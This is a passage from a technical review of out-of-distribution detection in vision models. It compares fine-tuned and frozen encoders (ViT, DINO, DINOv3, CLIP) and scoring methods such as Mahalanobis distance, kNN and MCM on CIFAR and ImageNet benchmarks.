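The small BiT network scored below the best earlier method, despite its large pretraining dataset. The large BiT classified CIFAR-100 slightly better than ViT-B did but was 5.4 points worse at detecting outliers, so classification accuracy doesn't explain the difference either. In the easier direction, where CIFAR-10 is the known dataset, the large BiT scored slightly lower than the small one (94.6% against 95.5%), and ViT-B scored 98.4%.

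Fort and colleagues take this as evidence that pretraining helps transformers and MLP-Mixer more than it helps BiT. That is plausible, but they didn't train any of these networks without pretraining, so the table can't separate the benefit of pretraining from that of the architecture. The four networks may also differ in how they were trained.

*OODformer* (Koner, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues, 2021) took much the same approach in the same year. It used a ViT-B and a Mahalanobis score with a separate covariance matrix for each class, and reached 96.1% with CIFAR-100 as the known dataset and 98.6% with CIFAR-10. The agreement makes it unlikely that the jump came from a peculiarity of one team's code.

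With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as outliers, a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, had an AUROC of 87.5% when trained from scratch. Pretraining on ImageNet and enlarging the CIFAR images raised this to 89.9%. DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size pretrained only on ImageNet-1K, reached 96.6%, although its classification accuracy was only half a point higher (97.6% against 97.1%). ViT-B, which is larger and was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, reached 98.6%. Of the total gain of 11.1 points, 2.4 came with pretraining and larger images, 6.7 with the change to a transformer, and 2.0 with the larger model and dataset.

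This breakdown depends on the order of the steps. The experiment included no transformer without pretraining, so the 6.7 points may include an extra benefit that transformers get from pretraining. Koner and colleagues regard large-scale pretraining as a precondition for most transformers, which would explain the omission. DeiT's training also used heavier image augmentation than usual, which may have improved its features.

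The advantage was much smaller on the one-class CIFAR-10 test. Koner and colleagues reached a mean AUROC of 95.7%, compared with 94.3% for CSI, which uses no outside images. CSI was slightly better on automobiles and dogs.

Koner and colleagues credit attention for the transformers' performance. They argue that it combines the parts of an object from anywhere in the image, which makes an outlier detectable by its missing or unfamiliar parts. MLP-Mixer doesn't fit this explanation well, since it has no attention and came within 0.2 points of ViT-B. But it does combine information from the whole image in every layer, so it could still be true that global mixing matters and attention is just one way of doing it. None of these studies tested this weaker claim directly.

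A later comparison also favours transformers, though it doesn't isolate the reason. In *Combining pre-trained Vision Transformers and CIDER for Out Of Domain Detection*, Jouet, Duhart and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 and a pretrained ViT on CIFAR-10 and found that the ViT did better under a variety of novelty scores. But the ViT has 87 million parameters and the ResNet has 11 million, and Jouet and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison is difficult. They then fine-tuned both networks with CIDER, a pair of losses that gathers each class into a tight cluster on a sphere and spreads the clusters apart, and report that it improved detection for both. The ordinary fine-tuning used in 2021 therefore left room for improvement.

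Larger models also improved detection. After the original experiments, Fort's team reached 98.0% on the harder CIFAR direction with a larger transformer, ViT-L, and 98.1% with an ensemble of transformers. Koner and colleagues reached 99.1% on the easier direction with ViT-L. The 2021 result of 96% is therefore no longer the best, although the jump in performance came with it.

### Did the pretraining labels matter?

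The transformers above learned from labelled images in ImageNet-21K, which covers thousands of kinds of object. To find out how much those labels contributed, Fort and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer that had been pretrained without labels.

It came from Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, who had developed a method called DINO. DINO uses two networks of the same design, a student and a teacher. The program cuts several crops from a photograph and gives all of them to the student, but only the large ones to the teacher. Each network turns a crop into a probability distribution over a fixed number of outputs that have no predefined meaning. The student learns to match the teacher's distribution for a different crop of the same photograph by minimising

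−Σₖ Pₜ(k) log Pₛ(k)

where Pₜ and Pₛ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for output k. After each step, the program moves the teacher's weights a small way towards the student's. Unlike SimCLR, DINO has no negatives, so both networks could in principle minimise the loss by giving every image the same output. Two adjustments to the teacher prevent this. Subtracting a running average keeps one output from dominating, and a low temperature keeps the probabilities from becoming uniform.

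After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the DINO transformer reached 89.0% accuracy and an AUROC of 88.8% against CIFAR-10. Since a more accurate model tends to detect outliers better, Fort and colleagues compared it with a ViT-B pretrained with labels, whose fine-tuning they had stopped early at 88.7% accuracy. That model had an AUROC of 93.1%. They attribute the 4.3-point gap to the pretraining labels.

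The two models almost certainly differ in their pretraining images as well. Fort and colleagues describe the DINO model as pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but Caron and colleagues say they trained on ImageNet, cite the paper on the 1,000-class version, and call the dataset ImageNet-1K in an appendix. The only other training set they describe is a collection of landmark photographs. If the checkpoint was one of their standard ImageNet models, it was pretrained without labels and on far fewer images than the model it was compared with, so the 4.3-point difference can't be credited to labels alone.

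Fort and colleagues' DINO model may also have needed better fine-tuning. It reached only 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100, whereas Caron and colleagues fine-tuned a DINO transformer of the same size to 91.7%, higher than the 90.8% they list for a counterpart pretrained on the same images with labels. When Fort and colleagues let the ViT-B pretrained with labels finish its fine-tuning, its accuracy rose by 2.2 points and its AUROC by 2.5, so a better-tuned DINO model might also have detected more outliers.

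The comparison does show that a model can do well without pretraining labels. The DINO model, which used labels only in fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, scored 88.8%, well above the 85% of the best earlier method. Pretraining labels might still have raised its score. Measuring their effect properly would require pretraining the same transformer on the same images with and without labels, then fine-tuning both equally well.

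Caron and colleagues also compared architectures by using DINO to train a ResNet-50 and a small ViT of about the same size on the same images, then testing how well the frozen features could classify ImageNet. With a linear classifier, the transformer was only slightly better (77.0% against 75.3%). With a vote among nearest neighbours, which relies entirely on distances, it was 7 points better (74.5% against 67.5%). This is classification and not novelty detection, but it suggests that a transformer's features can suit distances better even when the training data are the same. The architecture isn't sufficient on its own, however, because the same small transformer trained with MoCo v2, a newer version of MoCo, reached 72.7% with the linear classifier but only 64.4% with nearest neighbours.

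### A few examples of the outliers

Fort and colleagues reached much higher figures by giving the detector some outliers in advance, which they call few-shot outlier exposure. This method resembles Sehwag and colleagues' experiment with known outliers, but uses a classifier instead of distances.

Suppose there are K known classes and O outlier classes. The experimenter computes feature vectors for all the known training images and a handful of outliers, then trains a small classifier to sort them into K + O classes. The score is the total probability of the known classes:

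p(known | x) = p(1 | x) + p(2 | x) + … + p(K | x)

A low value marks an outlier. Because there are few outliers, the program repeats them during training. When CIFAR-100 is the known dataset and the outliers are one image from each CIFAR-10 class, the program repeats each of the ten outliers 500 times to match the 500 training images in each known class.

The table gives the AUROC for this pair, using the hybrid transformer with and without fine-tuning on CIFAR-100.

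| Images per outlier class | Frozen encoder | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.7% | 98.7% |
| 10 | 95.7% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 97.7% | 99.7% |

With the fine-tuned encoder, ten outlier images in total raised the AUROC from 96.2% to 98.7%. This encoder places images of a new class close together in feature space, so one example is often enough for the classifier to locate the rest. The frozen encoder needed far more examples, and its results depended more on having each example labeled with its outlier class. In a test with even less outlier information, the same paper gives CLIP, an image-text model, only the names of the outlier classes.

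These figures aren't comparable with the 96%, because the task is different. The test outliers belong to the same ten classes as the examples, so a detector given a horse and a truck only has to recognise other horses and trucks. This is close to ordinary classification with very few training images. The experiment included no outliers from classes missing from the examples, so we can't tell whether the examples help detect those.

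Few-shot exposure is still useful for a system that people retrain regularly. Fort and colleagues have in mind a team that adds each outlier to the training data once someone has found it. The 98.7% is a reasonable guide to how well such a system would detect more images of that kind, but the system would have to detect the first one without any examples.

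## Do frozen features suffice, or must the encoder be fine-tuned?

The 2021 transformers reached 96% only after researchers had fine-tuned them on labelled images of the known classes. Fine-tuning requires those labels and a separate copy of the network for every task. A frozen encoder needs neither. Frozen encoders were already good enough for some kinds of novelty detection in 2020, but they took longer to become competitive on near-OOD tasks. The best ones now come within a few points of fine-tuned encoders, although this comparison mixes old and new encoders.

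### The case for fine-tuning

In the plot by Fort and colleagues, the frozen transformer separated sunflowers from turtles, but the automobiles' Mahalanobis distances stood out only after fine-tuning. This is probably because general-purpose features also record pose, background and lighting, which vary widely within a class. Fine-tuning reduces that variation, so a given displacement from the class mean becomes more unusual.

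The experiment with known outliers is stronger evidence for fine-tuning than a two-dimensional plot of three classes, especially when CIFAR-10 is the known dataset. Fort and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the frozen features with 100 images from each of the 100 outlier classes, and it reached an AUROC of 97.4%. The same encoder, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, reached 98.5% with the ordinary Mahalanobis score and no outliers, so even 10,000 labelled outliers didn't make up for the lack of fine-tuning. When CIFAR-100 was the known dataset, labelled outliers did make up for it. The frozen encoder needed between 10 and 100 images per outlier class to overtake the fine-tuned encoder's 96.2%.

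### Nearest neighbours on frozen ImageNet features

Researchers in one-class anomaly detection, where the known data usually form a single class, were already getting good results without fine-tuning. In *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection*, Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen (2020) used a frozen ResNet-101, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. They scored each test image by the mean squared distance from its feature vector to the k nearest known vectors. Two neighbours usually worked best, though the choice of k made little difference.

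On the one-class CIFAR-10 test this gave a mean AUROC of 92.5%, against 90.1% for the network trained to predict rotations and shifts. About two thirds of the advantage comes from the airplane class, where the frozen features scored 93.9% and the rotation network 77.5%. The rotation network was better on birds, horses and ships. CSI surpassed the frozen features later that year, reaching 94.3% without any outside images.

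Frozen ImageNet features had a clearer advantage when known images were scarce. With ten training images per flower species, the frozen encoder scored 93.9% and the rotation network 65.9%. On bird species, with about 30 images each, the scores were 95.2% and 64.4%. ImageNet includes many birds, which may have helped, but the frozen encoder also did better on white blood cells under a microscope (82.9% against 60.5%) and on aerial photographs (92.2% against 83.2%). Part of the gap on those last two datasets is due to the weakness of rotation prediction on images that have no right way up, rather than to the strength of the ImageNet features.

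All these tests have one known class. When Bergman and colleagues instead treated nine CIFAR-10 classes as known, without using their labels, and the tenth as the outlier, the mean AUROC was only 71.7%. The same test on CIFAR-100 gave 71.0%. A rival method that predicted geometric transformations scored lower, with 61.7% on CIFAR-10 and 57.3% on CIFAR-100.

The drop isn't surprising. When horses are the only known class, most outliers, such as ships and frogs, look little like a horse. But the detector has to distinguish cats from dogs when every class except cats is known, and thousands of its stored vectors come from dog images. Success on the one-class test is therefore weak evidence about near-OOD detection with many known classes.

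The method is still in use. *PANDA*, discussed below, builds on it, and *Quantifying Statistical Significance of Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection via Selective Inference* (2025) applies statistical tests to nearest-neighbour detection, including detection that uses features from pretrained networks.

### How training on one class can ruin the features

Reiss, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *PANDA*, tried to improve the frozen features by training further on the known class. If ψ(x) is the feature vector of image x and c is the mean of the known vectors before training, the obvious loss is

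L = Σ ‖ψ(x) − c‖²

which pulls the known images together. The trouble is that the loss is zero when the network maps every image to c, and then outliers land there too. Reiss and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse. They warn that the features can lose useful distinctions well before they collapse completely.

In a plotted example from CIFAR-100, known images and outliers both move towards the centre during training, but the known images move faster at first. If their mean distance falls from 10 to 5 while an outlier's falls from 14 to 10, the outlier's distance relative to the known images rises from 1.4 to 2, which makes it easier to detect. With more training, the ratio falls again. The aim is to stop near the peak, which is difficult because the user has no outliers to find it with.

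They tested three remedies. The simplest stops training after a fixed number of steps. Another saves copies of the network during training, computes the distance ratio for each test image under every copy, and uses the largest. The third, elastic regularisation, adds a penalty on changes to the pretrained weights:

L + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ⁰ is its pretrained value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the average squared gradient of the original ImageNet loss with respect to that weight, so the penalty is largest for changes to the weights that most affect ImageNet classification. Even with the penalty, fine-tuning every layer tended to cause collapse, and they recommend training only the last two blocks of the network.

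The table gives mean AUROC on one-class tests. All four columns start from ImageNet features.

| Known data | Frozen, kNN | Fixed stopping | Stopping per image | Elastic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | 96.2% | 95.9% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (20 broad classes) | 94.1% | 94.8% | 94.6% | 94.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST (greyscale clothing) | 94.5% | 95.4% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| Cats and dogs | 96.0% | 91.9% | 95.7% | 97.3% |
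| DIOR (aerial photographs) | 93.0% | 95.4% | 95.6% | 94.3% |

The elastic penalty never made the frozen features worse, but outside CIFAR-10 it gained at most 1.3 points. Fixed stopping did about as well or better on most datasets, but lost 4.1 points on cats and dogs. That failure matters more than the average because a user without outliers to test on couldn't detect it. Reported scores for the frozen baseline also vary. Bergman and colleagues had reported 89.3% for the same method on CIFAR-100, presumably with a different network or settings.

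Reiss and colleagues also fine-tuned the encoder to separate the known class from a large outside collection of small photographs. This raised the CIFAR-10 score to 98.9%, but the score on cats and dogs was 94.5%, lower than with the frozen encoder. On Fashion-MNIST the score was 91.8%. They suggest that the network may have learned to detect colour, which can't separate one greyscale garment from another, because the outside photographs were in colour and the clothing images were not.

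Pretraining doesn't help every kind of detector. Starting the rotation-predicting detector from pretrained weights lowered its CIFAR-10 score from 90.1% to 86.6%. This detector relies on the network failing to recognise the rotation of unfamiliar objects. A pretrained network fails less often because it can use general clues such as the position of the sky. Pretraining raised rotation accuracy on outliers from 51.6% to 61.3% and narrowed the gap between known images and outliers.

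### Frozen DINOv3 encoders

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, returned to the harder setting of many known classes and no labels. They compared two very different detectors on the same feature vectors from frozen encoders. The main encoders were the small, base and large versions (ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L) of DINOv3, a recent successor to DINO.

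One detector is the label-free Mahalanobis score, which Sehwag and colleagues had used on features trained from scratch. It fits a single mean and covariance to all the known data, so it treats airplanes, cats and trucks as one cluster and can't use the gaps between the classes.

The other detector, ReSCOPED, measures the shape of the distribution around the test vector. It trains a small diffusion model, with about 8 million parameters, to remove random noise from the known feature vectors. To do this, the model has to learn in which direction and how steeply the density of the data rises at each point, a quantity called the score function, s(z). ReSCOPED then computes

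T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z)

where κ(z), the negative of the sum of the diagonal derivatives of s, measures how sharply the density curves.

For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, s(z) = −z and κ = d, so T = ‖z‖²/d. When d is large, nearly all draws lie about √d from the centre, which gives T ≈ 1. A vector at the centre has the highest density but gives T = 0, and almost no draws fall there. ReSCOPED estimates which values of T are common among the known data and flags any test image whose value is rare, whether high or low. By contrast, a vector at the centre gets the lowest possible Mahalanobis novelty score.

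Before computing features for the small-image datasets, Barkley and colleagues shrank every image to 32 × 32 pixels, the size of the CIFAR and house-number images, and then enlarged it to the encoder's input size. Otherwise, the higher-resolution face photographs from CelebA would reach the encoder sharper than the CIFAR images, and a detector could separate the two by sharpness alone. The step does not affect the comparison of CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, because all of those images start at the same size. For the ImageNet tests, they resized each image directly to 224 × 224 pixels.

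The table gives the AUROC. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K.

| Known data and outliers | Detector | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 86.4% | 92.3% | 97.0% |
| | ReSCOPED | 86.4% | 91.9% | 96.9% |
| ImageNet-200, SSB-hard | Mahalanobis | 71.4% | 79.5% | 86.5% |
| | ReSCOPED | 61.7% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet-200, NINCO | Mahalanobis | 70.0% | 80.0% | 90.8% |
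| | ReSCOPED | 61.2% | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Mahalanobis | 99.7% | 99.0% | 98.3% |
| | ReSCOPED | 99.4% | 96.8% | 96.9% |

On the three near-OOD pairs, a larger encoder greatly improves both detectors. The large model's Mahalanobis score on NINCO is nearly 21 points above the small model's. On house numbers, scores fall slightly as the encoder grows, but all are high. Both detectors scored above 99% at every size when CelebA was either the known data or the outliers, and when house numbers were the known data, so those tests don't show which encoder size is better.

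Barkley and colleagues emphasise that the choice of detector matters less as the encoder grows. Averaged over the two ImageNet-200 tests, the gap between Mahalanobis and ReSCOPED shrinks from 9.3 points with the small model to 3.7 with the base model and 0.5 with the large one. Mahalanobis is ahead with the small model and ReSCOPED with the base model. On the CIFAR pair the two detectors are already equal with the small model, so the evidence for convergence on images comes only from the ImageNet-200 tests, which use two outlier sets but the same known data. Results on text, with Qwen3 language models as encoders, give some further support. The gap on one sentiment benchmark falls from 17.5 points at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.2 at 4 billion, though on a benchmark of user requests the detectors are never more than a point apart.

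Size and recency alone don't determine which encoder works best. At the base size, with the Mahalanobis score and CIFAR-100 as outliers, the original DINO reached 89.5%, DINOv2 95.2% and DINOv3 92.3%. The newer DINOv3 was therefore worse than DINOv2 on this near-OOD task, but it was far better on house numbers, where the three scored 76.1%, 82.9% and 99.0%. With DINOv2, the two detectors also differed by 5.8 points on the CIFAR pair, so how closely they agree depends on the encoder family as well as its size. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found no single encoder whose kNN score reached 94% on all four of its benchmarks. The encoder that did best on near-OOD images with CIFAR-100 as the known data did very badly on images with altered appearance when CIFAR-10 was the known data.

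Fine-tuned encoders still score higher than these frozen ones in both CIFAR directions. In the harder direction, ReSCOPED on the large DINOv3 reached an AUROC of 94.3%, which Barkley and colleagues describe as closely matching the fine-tuned models of 2021. The best single model in the main 2021 experiments had 96.2%, and a fine-tuned ViT-L later reached 98.0%. In the easier direction, the frozen ViT-L had 97.0% and a fine-tuned ViT-L had 99.1%, so the frozen model ranked 3 pairs in 100 wrongly and the fine-tuned one fewer than 1.

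The frozen DINOv3 encoder does this without class labels, but it also benefits from several years of improvements in pretraining. Barkley and colleagues tested an older frozen ViT-B, pretrained with labels, and its Mahalanobis score on the easier CIFAR pair was 86.9%. Fort and colleagues got 98.4% from a fine-tuned ViT-B. The comparison is loose, since the fine-tuned result also used a separate mean for each class, but it suggests that the 2021 advice to fine-tune was right for the encoders available then. Frozen features have since improved, but Barkley and colleagues didn't fine-tune DINOv3, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning would improve it further.

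They acknowledge that they tested only two detectors and didn't cover every kind of encoder, data or application. They want further tests with other detectors and on harder tasks where current features still leave room for improvement. They also cite OpenOOD v1.5 and a 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues, *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which both reported earlier that simple scores such as kNN gave competitive results on DINOv2 or similar encoders.

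### Adapting CLIP without changing its encoders

Some methods train on the known classes without changing the encoder. *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (Ming and Li, 2023) studies these methods with CLIP. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and it places matching images and captions close together. The text encoder turns a phrase such as "a photo of a" plus a class name into a vector for that class. An image counts as novel if its vector isn't close to any class vector.

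Prompt learning replaces the words "a photo of a" with a few vectors learned from labelled images. Ming and Li tested CoOp, which learns one set of vectors for all images, and CoCoOp, which also adjusts the vectors for each image. They compared these with TipAdaptor, which requires no training. It stores the features of the labelled images, then sums a test image's similarity to these features and its similarity to the class name. A variant, TipAdaptorF, trains the stored features.

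They used 16 images per class from Caltech-101, a varied collection of objects. The table gives FPR@95, the share of outliers that the detector accepts, averaged over four outlier datasets. The middle column uses the similarity to the closest class. The last column uses a softmax over the similarities to all classes, so an image scores higher when it matches one class much better than the rest.

| Method | Closest class | With softmax |
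|---|---|---|
| CLIP without adaptation | 38.0% | 15.3% |
| TipAdaptor (no training) | 13.9% | 6.2% |
| TipAdaptorF | 14.8% | 6.1% |
| CoOp | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| CoCoOp | 5.9% | 5.0% |

Ming and Li conclude that this kind of tuning improves detection when the score suits it, but most of the drop from 38.0% to 5.9% is possible without any training. Changing the score alone brings unadapted CLIP down to 15.3%, and storing the labelled images brings it to 6.2%. Prompt learning gains at most another 1.2 points. With the softmax score, CoOp does slightly worse than TipAdaptor.

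These methods are safer than full fine-tuning because they leave the image vectors unchanged. Prompt learning moves only the class vectors, and the resulting angles differ by only a few degrees from those of unadapted CLIP. It can place a class vector badly, but it can't remove distinctions between images that the encoder already captures. What it can achieve is also limited, because it can't add distinctions that the frozen encoder lacks.

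The outliers in these tests were scenes, textures and plants, which are easy to tell from the narrower sets of known classes. When the known classes were car models, pet breeds or dishes, unadapted CLIP already had an average AUROC of at least 99.5%. In the harder test, which used all of ImageNet-1K as the known data, CoOp with the softmax score still accepted 37.7% of outliers. These results provide little evidence about how well the methods detect an unfamiliar bird species among familiar ones.

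### When to fine-tune

The evidence for full fine-tuning is strongest when the known classes have labels, each class has at least hundreds of images, and the outliers resemble the known classes. The strongest CIFAR results still come from that setting. Labels matter because an encoder trained to separate the classes can't minimize its loss by mapping every image to the same point.

If the known data form a single class, that protection is gone, and the frozen encoder is the better starting point. With thousands of known images, further training under an elastic penalty can add a point or two, sometimes more. With only a few dozen, the evidence favours a frozen encoder and a kNN score. A Mahalanobis score needs enough images to estimate the covariance. When Ming and Li tested one on CLIP's image features alone, with 16 images per class, it accepted 46.3% of outliers. They attribute this to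 both the shortage of images and the shape of the feature distribution.

With many unlabelled known classes, a large modern encoder and a simple distance now work well, at least on the CIFAR pair. They also suit an organisation that already runs the encoder for another purpose, since the Mahalanobis score adds almost no computation. If this approach still misses outliers closely related to the known classes, a better distance may be worth trying before any training. Ahmadian and colleagues kept a DINO encoder frozen and rescaled its feature directions according to how the known data vary around the test image's nearest neighbour. This worked considerably better than plain kNN at finding new species and other fine-grained novelties.

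## How do CLIP-style models detect novel images?

A detector built on CLIP can measure the distance from a test image to the known images or, because CLIP has a text encoder, to the names of the known classes. The two methods need different information and make different mistakes. With the same encoder, distances to names usually beat a plain Mahalanobis score, but a modified Mahalanobis score does at least as well as distances to names on most near-OOD tests with large encoders.

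### Training on images and captions

CLIP's pretraining data are 400 million images from the internet, each with a piece of text. A training step takes a batch of N pairs. The image encoder turns image i into a vector uᵢ, the text encoder turns its caption into a vector vᵢ, and the program scales both to length one. The loss for image i is

ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(uᵢ·vᵢ / T) / Σₖ exp(uᵢ·vₖ / T) ]

This is SimCLR's loss with captions in place of second views. Each image's own caption is the positive, and the other N − 1 captions are the negatives. The program computes the same loss for each caption against all the images, then updates both encoders.

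CLIP treats two photographs of wolves as a negative pair, as SimCLR does, but their captions probably both mention a wolf, so the loss draws both images towards the same part of the embedding space. CLIP's features should therefore capture what people mention in captions well, and what they leave out less well.

As *NegRefine* (2025) describes, CLIP can classify an image without further training by choosing the class whose sentence, such as "This is a dog", has the highest cosine similarity to the image. Like an ordinary classifier, it always assigns one of the given classes, even when the image belongs to none of them.

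### Distance to images and distance to names

An image-based detector ignores the text encoder and applies a Mahalanobis or kNN score to the image features, just as with any other encoder.

A text-based detector needs no images of the known classes. The standard method is maximum concept matching (MCM), which Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, introduced. For K known classes, let sⱼ be the cosine similarity between the test image and the sentence "this is a photo of a" followed by the name of class j. The score is

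MCM(x) = maxⱼ exp(sⱼ / T) / Σₖ exp(sₖ / T)

and a low value marks an outlier. Ming and colleagues set T to 1 in most of their experiments.

Suppose the known classes are cat, dog and horse, and the detector receives a photograph of a dog and one of a goat with these similarities:

| Image | "cat" | "dog" | "horse" | Highest similarity | MCM, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.350 |
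| Goat | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.337 |

The highest similarity alone can't separate the two images, but MCM can, because the dog matches one name clearly better than the others, while the goat matches all three about equally. At T = 1, the MCM score is close to (1 + highest similarity − mean similarity) / K, so it mostly measures how far the highest similarity exceeds the mean. The two scores are almost the same because both are close to 0.333, the lowest possible value with three classes, but AUROC depends only on their order.

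With ImageNet-1K as the known data and a threshold that accepted 95% of known images, MCM accepted an average of 42.7% of outliers across four outlier datasets. Using the highest similarity without MCM's softmax accepted 69.1%. But with pet breeds as the known classes, the softmax raised the share of outliers accepted from 0.1% to 1.7%.

MCM scores an image by how much better it matches one class name than the others, so it can miss near-OOD images. A wolf may match "dog" much better than "cat" or "horse" and score as high as a real dog. MCM can also mistake a known image for a novel one when many of the known classes are closely related, because the image may match several names almost equally well and get a low score.

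### What happens when the detector knows the outliers' names

Fort and colleagues tested text distances with CIFAR-100 as the known dataset and CIFAR-10 as the novel one, using a base-size CLIP model and no training on either. With only the 100 known class names, AUROC was 69.5%, far below the best earlier method's 85%. They then added the ten CIFAR-10 class names, applied a softmax to all 110 similarities, and scored each image by the total probability of the known names, as in their few-shot experiments. This raised AUROC to 94.7%.

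With CIFAR-10 as the known dataset, AUROC was 89.2% using only the known class names and again 94.7% using both lists of names. The second figure had to stay the same because swapping the datasets replaces each score with one minus itself. With CIFAR-100 as the known dataset and house numbers as the outliers, adding the one outlier name "number" raised AUROC from 93.1% to 99.7%.

The many related classes in CIFAR-100 probably contribute to the low 69.5%. The dataset has five kinds of tree, so the model may split its probability for a photograph of an oak between "oak", "maple" and "willow", which makes its prediction look uncertain. A CIFAR-10 automobile might match "pickup truck" better than any other CIFAR-100 label and so look familiar.

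As in the few-shot experiments, the 94.7% was measured on an easier task, because every test image belongs to one of the 110 listed classes. The experiment doesn't show how the detector would treat something on neither list, such as an accordion. Fort and colleagues call their method a weak form of outlier exposure, intended for applications where people know the names of likely outliers but have no pictures of them. The operator of a wildlife camera can list "person" and "car" in advance, but not a species that nobody expected. Ming and colleagues object that such a list is usually impossible to obtain. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, a 2025 survey, classifies detectors by whether they are given images of the outliers, their names, both or neither, which is useful to check before comparing two published figures.

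The outlier names matter much less on this pair with larger encoders. In *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues (2023) used ViT-G, a CLIP model with 1.8 billion parameters, pretrained on two billion image-text pairs. ViT-G reached 94.2% with only the CIFAR-100 names.

NegLabel (2024) adds outlier names without knowing what the outliers will be. It selects thousands of words from WordNet, a lexical database, that are least similar to the known names, then scores an image much as Fort and colleagues did. With ImageNet-1K as the known data, *OODD* (2025) reports an average AUROC of 94.2% for NegLabel and 90.8% for MCM on the same four outlier datasets.

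The near-OOD results are less consistent. *ClusterMine* (Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues, 2025) compared MCM and NegLabel on a large CLIP encoder, ViT-H. The two methods were level on NINCO, NegLabel was 3 points better on SSB-hard, and MCM was 7 points better on ImageNet-OOD, another set of outliers from ImageNet-21K. One possible reason is that NegLabel's words are chosen to be unlike the known class names, so they may not describe outliers that resemble the known classes.

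### Which distance wins on the same encoder?

Ming and colleagues compared MCM with the Mahalanobis score on image features from the same base-size CLIP encoder. With ImageNet-1K as the known data and mostly far-OOD outliers, MCM had an AUROC of 90.8% and Mahalanobis 73.1%. For a near-OOD test, they used ten ImageNet classes as the known data and twenty similar classes as outliers, with pairs such as dog and wolf. MCM had an AUROC of 98.7% and Mahalanobis 85.6%. At the usual threshold, MCM accepted 5% of the outliers as known and Mahalanobis 78%.

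The image distance was slightly better in a test with photographs of birds, where the outliers had the same kinds of background but no bird (99.6% against 98.4%). The other results seem to show that text works better, but the comparison included only one image distance.

Adaloglou and colleagues' 2023 comparison added a nearest-neighbour score and the relative Mahalanobis score, which is

minⱼ (z − μⱼ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μⱼ) − (z − μ₀)ᵀ S₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀)

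where μ₀ and S₀ are the mean and covariance of all the known images together, ignoring their classes. The second term measures how unusual the image is compared with the known data as a whole. A direction in which the classes don't differ adds about the same amount to both terms and cancels out, so the directions that distinguish the classes count for more.

The table gives the AUROC on ViT-G features. All four pairs are near-OOD or otherwise difficult.

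| Known data and outliers | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | MCM | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 73.1% | 87.6% | 94.2% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 91.1% | 98.2% | 97.3% | 98.8% |
| ImageNet-1K, ImageNet-O | 88.1% | 88.0% | 88.1% | 92.4% |
| ImageNet-1K, NINCO | 81.5% | 84.0% | 83.4% | 89.3% |

In the first row, MCM is 21 points ahead of the plain Mahalanobis score and 2 points behind the relative one. All the scores use the same encoder, so these differences come entirely from the score and the information it uses. MCM does remarkably well for a score that needs only the names of the known classes. Relative Mahalanobis needs labelled images of every known class, and the nearest-neighbour score needs unlabelled images.

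The 2025 results in *ClusterMine* also cover far-OOD data. The known data are ImageNet-1K and the encoder is ViT-H, with newer weights.

| Outliers | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | MCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO (near) | 85.2% | 89.3% | 88.8% |
| ImageNet-OOD (near) | 90.7% | 89.5% | 89.7% |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 91.0% | 94.3% | 96.6% |
| iNaturalist plants (far) | 87.2% | 91.6% | 96.6% |
| Textures (far) | 94.8% | 90.6% | 91.8% |

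An image distance performs best on both near-OOD sets, but by a point or less. Text is clearly better on OpenImage-O and plants, and plain Mahalanobis is best on textures. So with a strong encoder, the choice between images and text matters less than Ming and colleagues' results suggested, and the better choice depends on the outliers.

Neither the nearest-neighbour distance nor the text-based distance can correct a bad image vector. In 2023, Adaloglou and colleagues made changes invisible to people in CIFAR-10 images so that the images' ViT-G features matched those of randomly chosen CIFAR-100 images. The nearest-neighbour AUROC fell from 87.6% to 50.3%, and the text-based AUROC fell from 94.2% to 49.5%.

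### The gap between images and text

Contrastive training makes an image more similar to its own caption than to other captions, but the two can still be far apart. *GP-Adapter* (2026) shows that CLIP's image and text vectors form separate clusters with a systematic offset, usually called the modality gap. When Ming and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as the known data, the threshold that accepted 95% of known images was a cosine similarity of only about 0.26, or an angle of 75°. Image-to-image similarities are therefore on a different scale from image-to-name similarities, so a kNN search through a mixed store of known images and class names would return mostly images.

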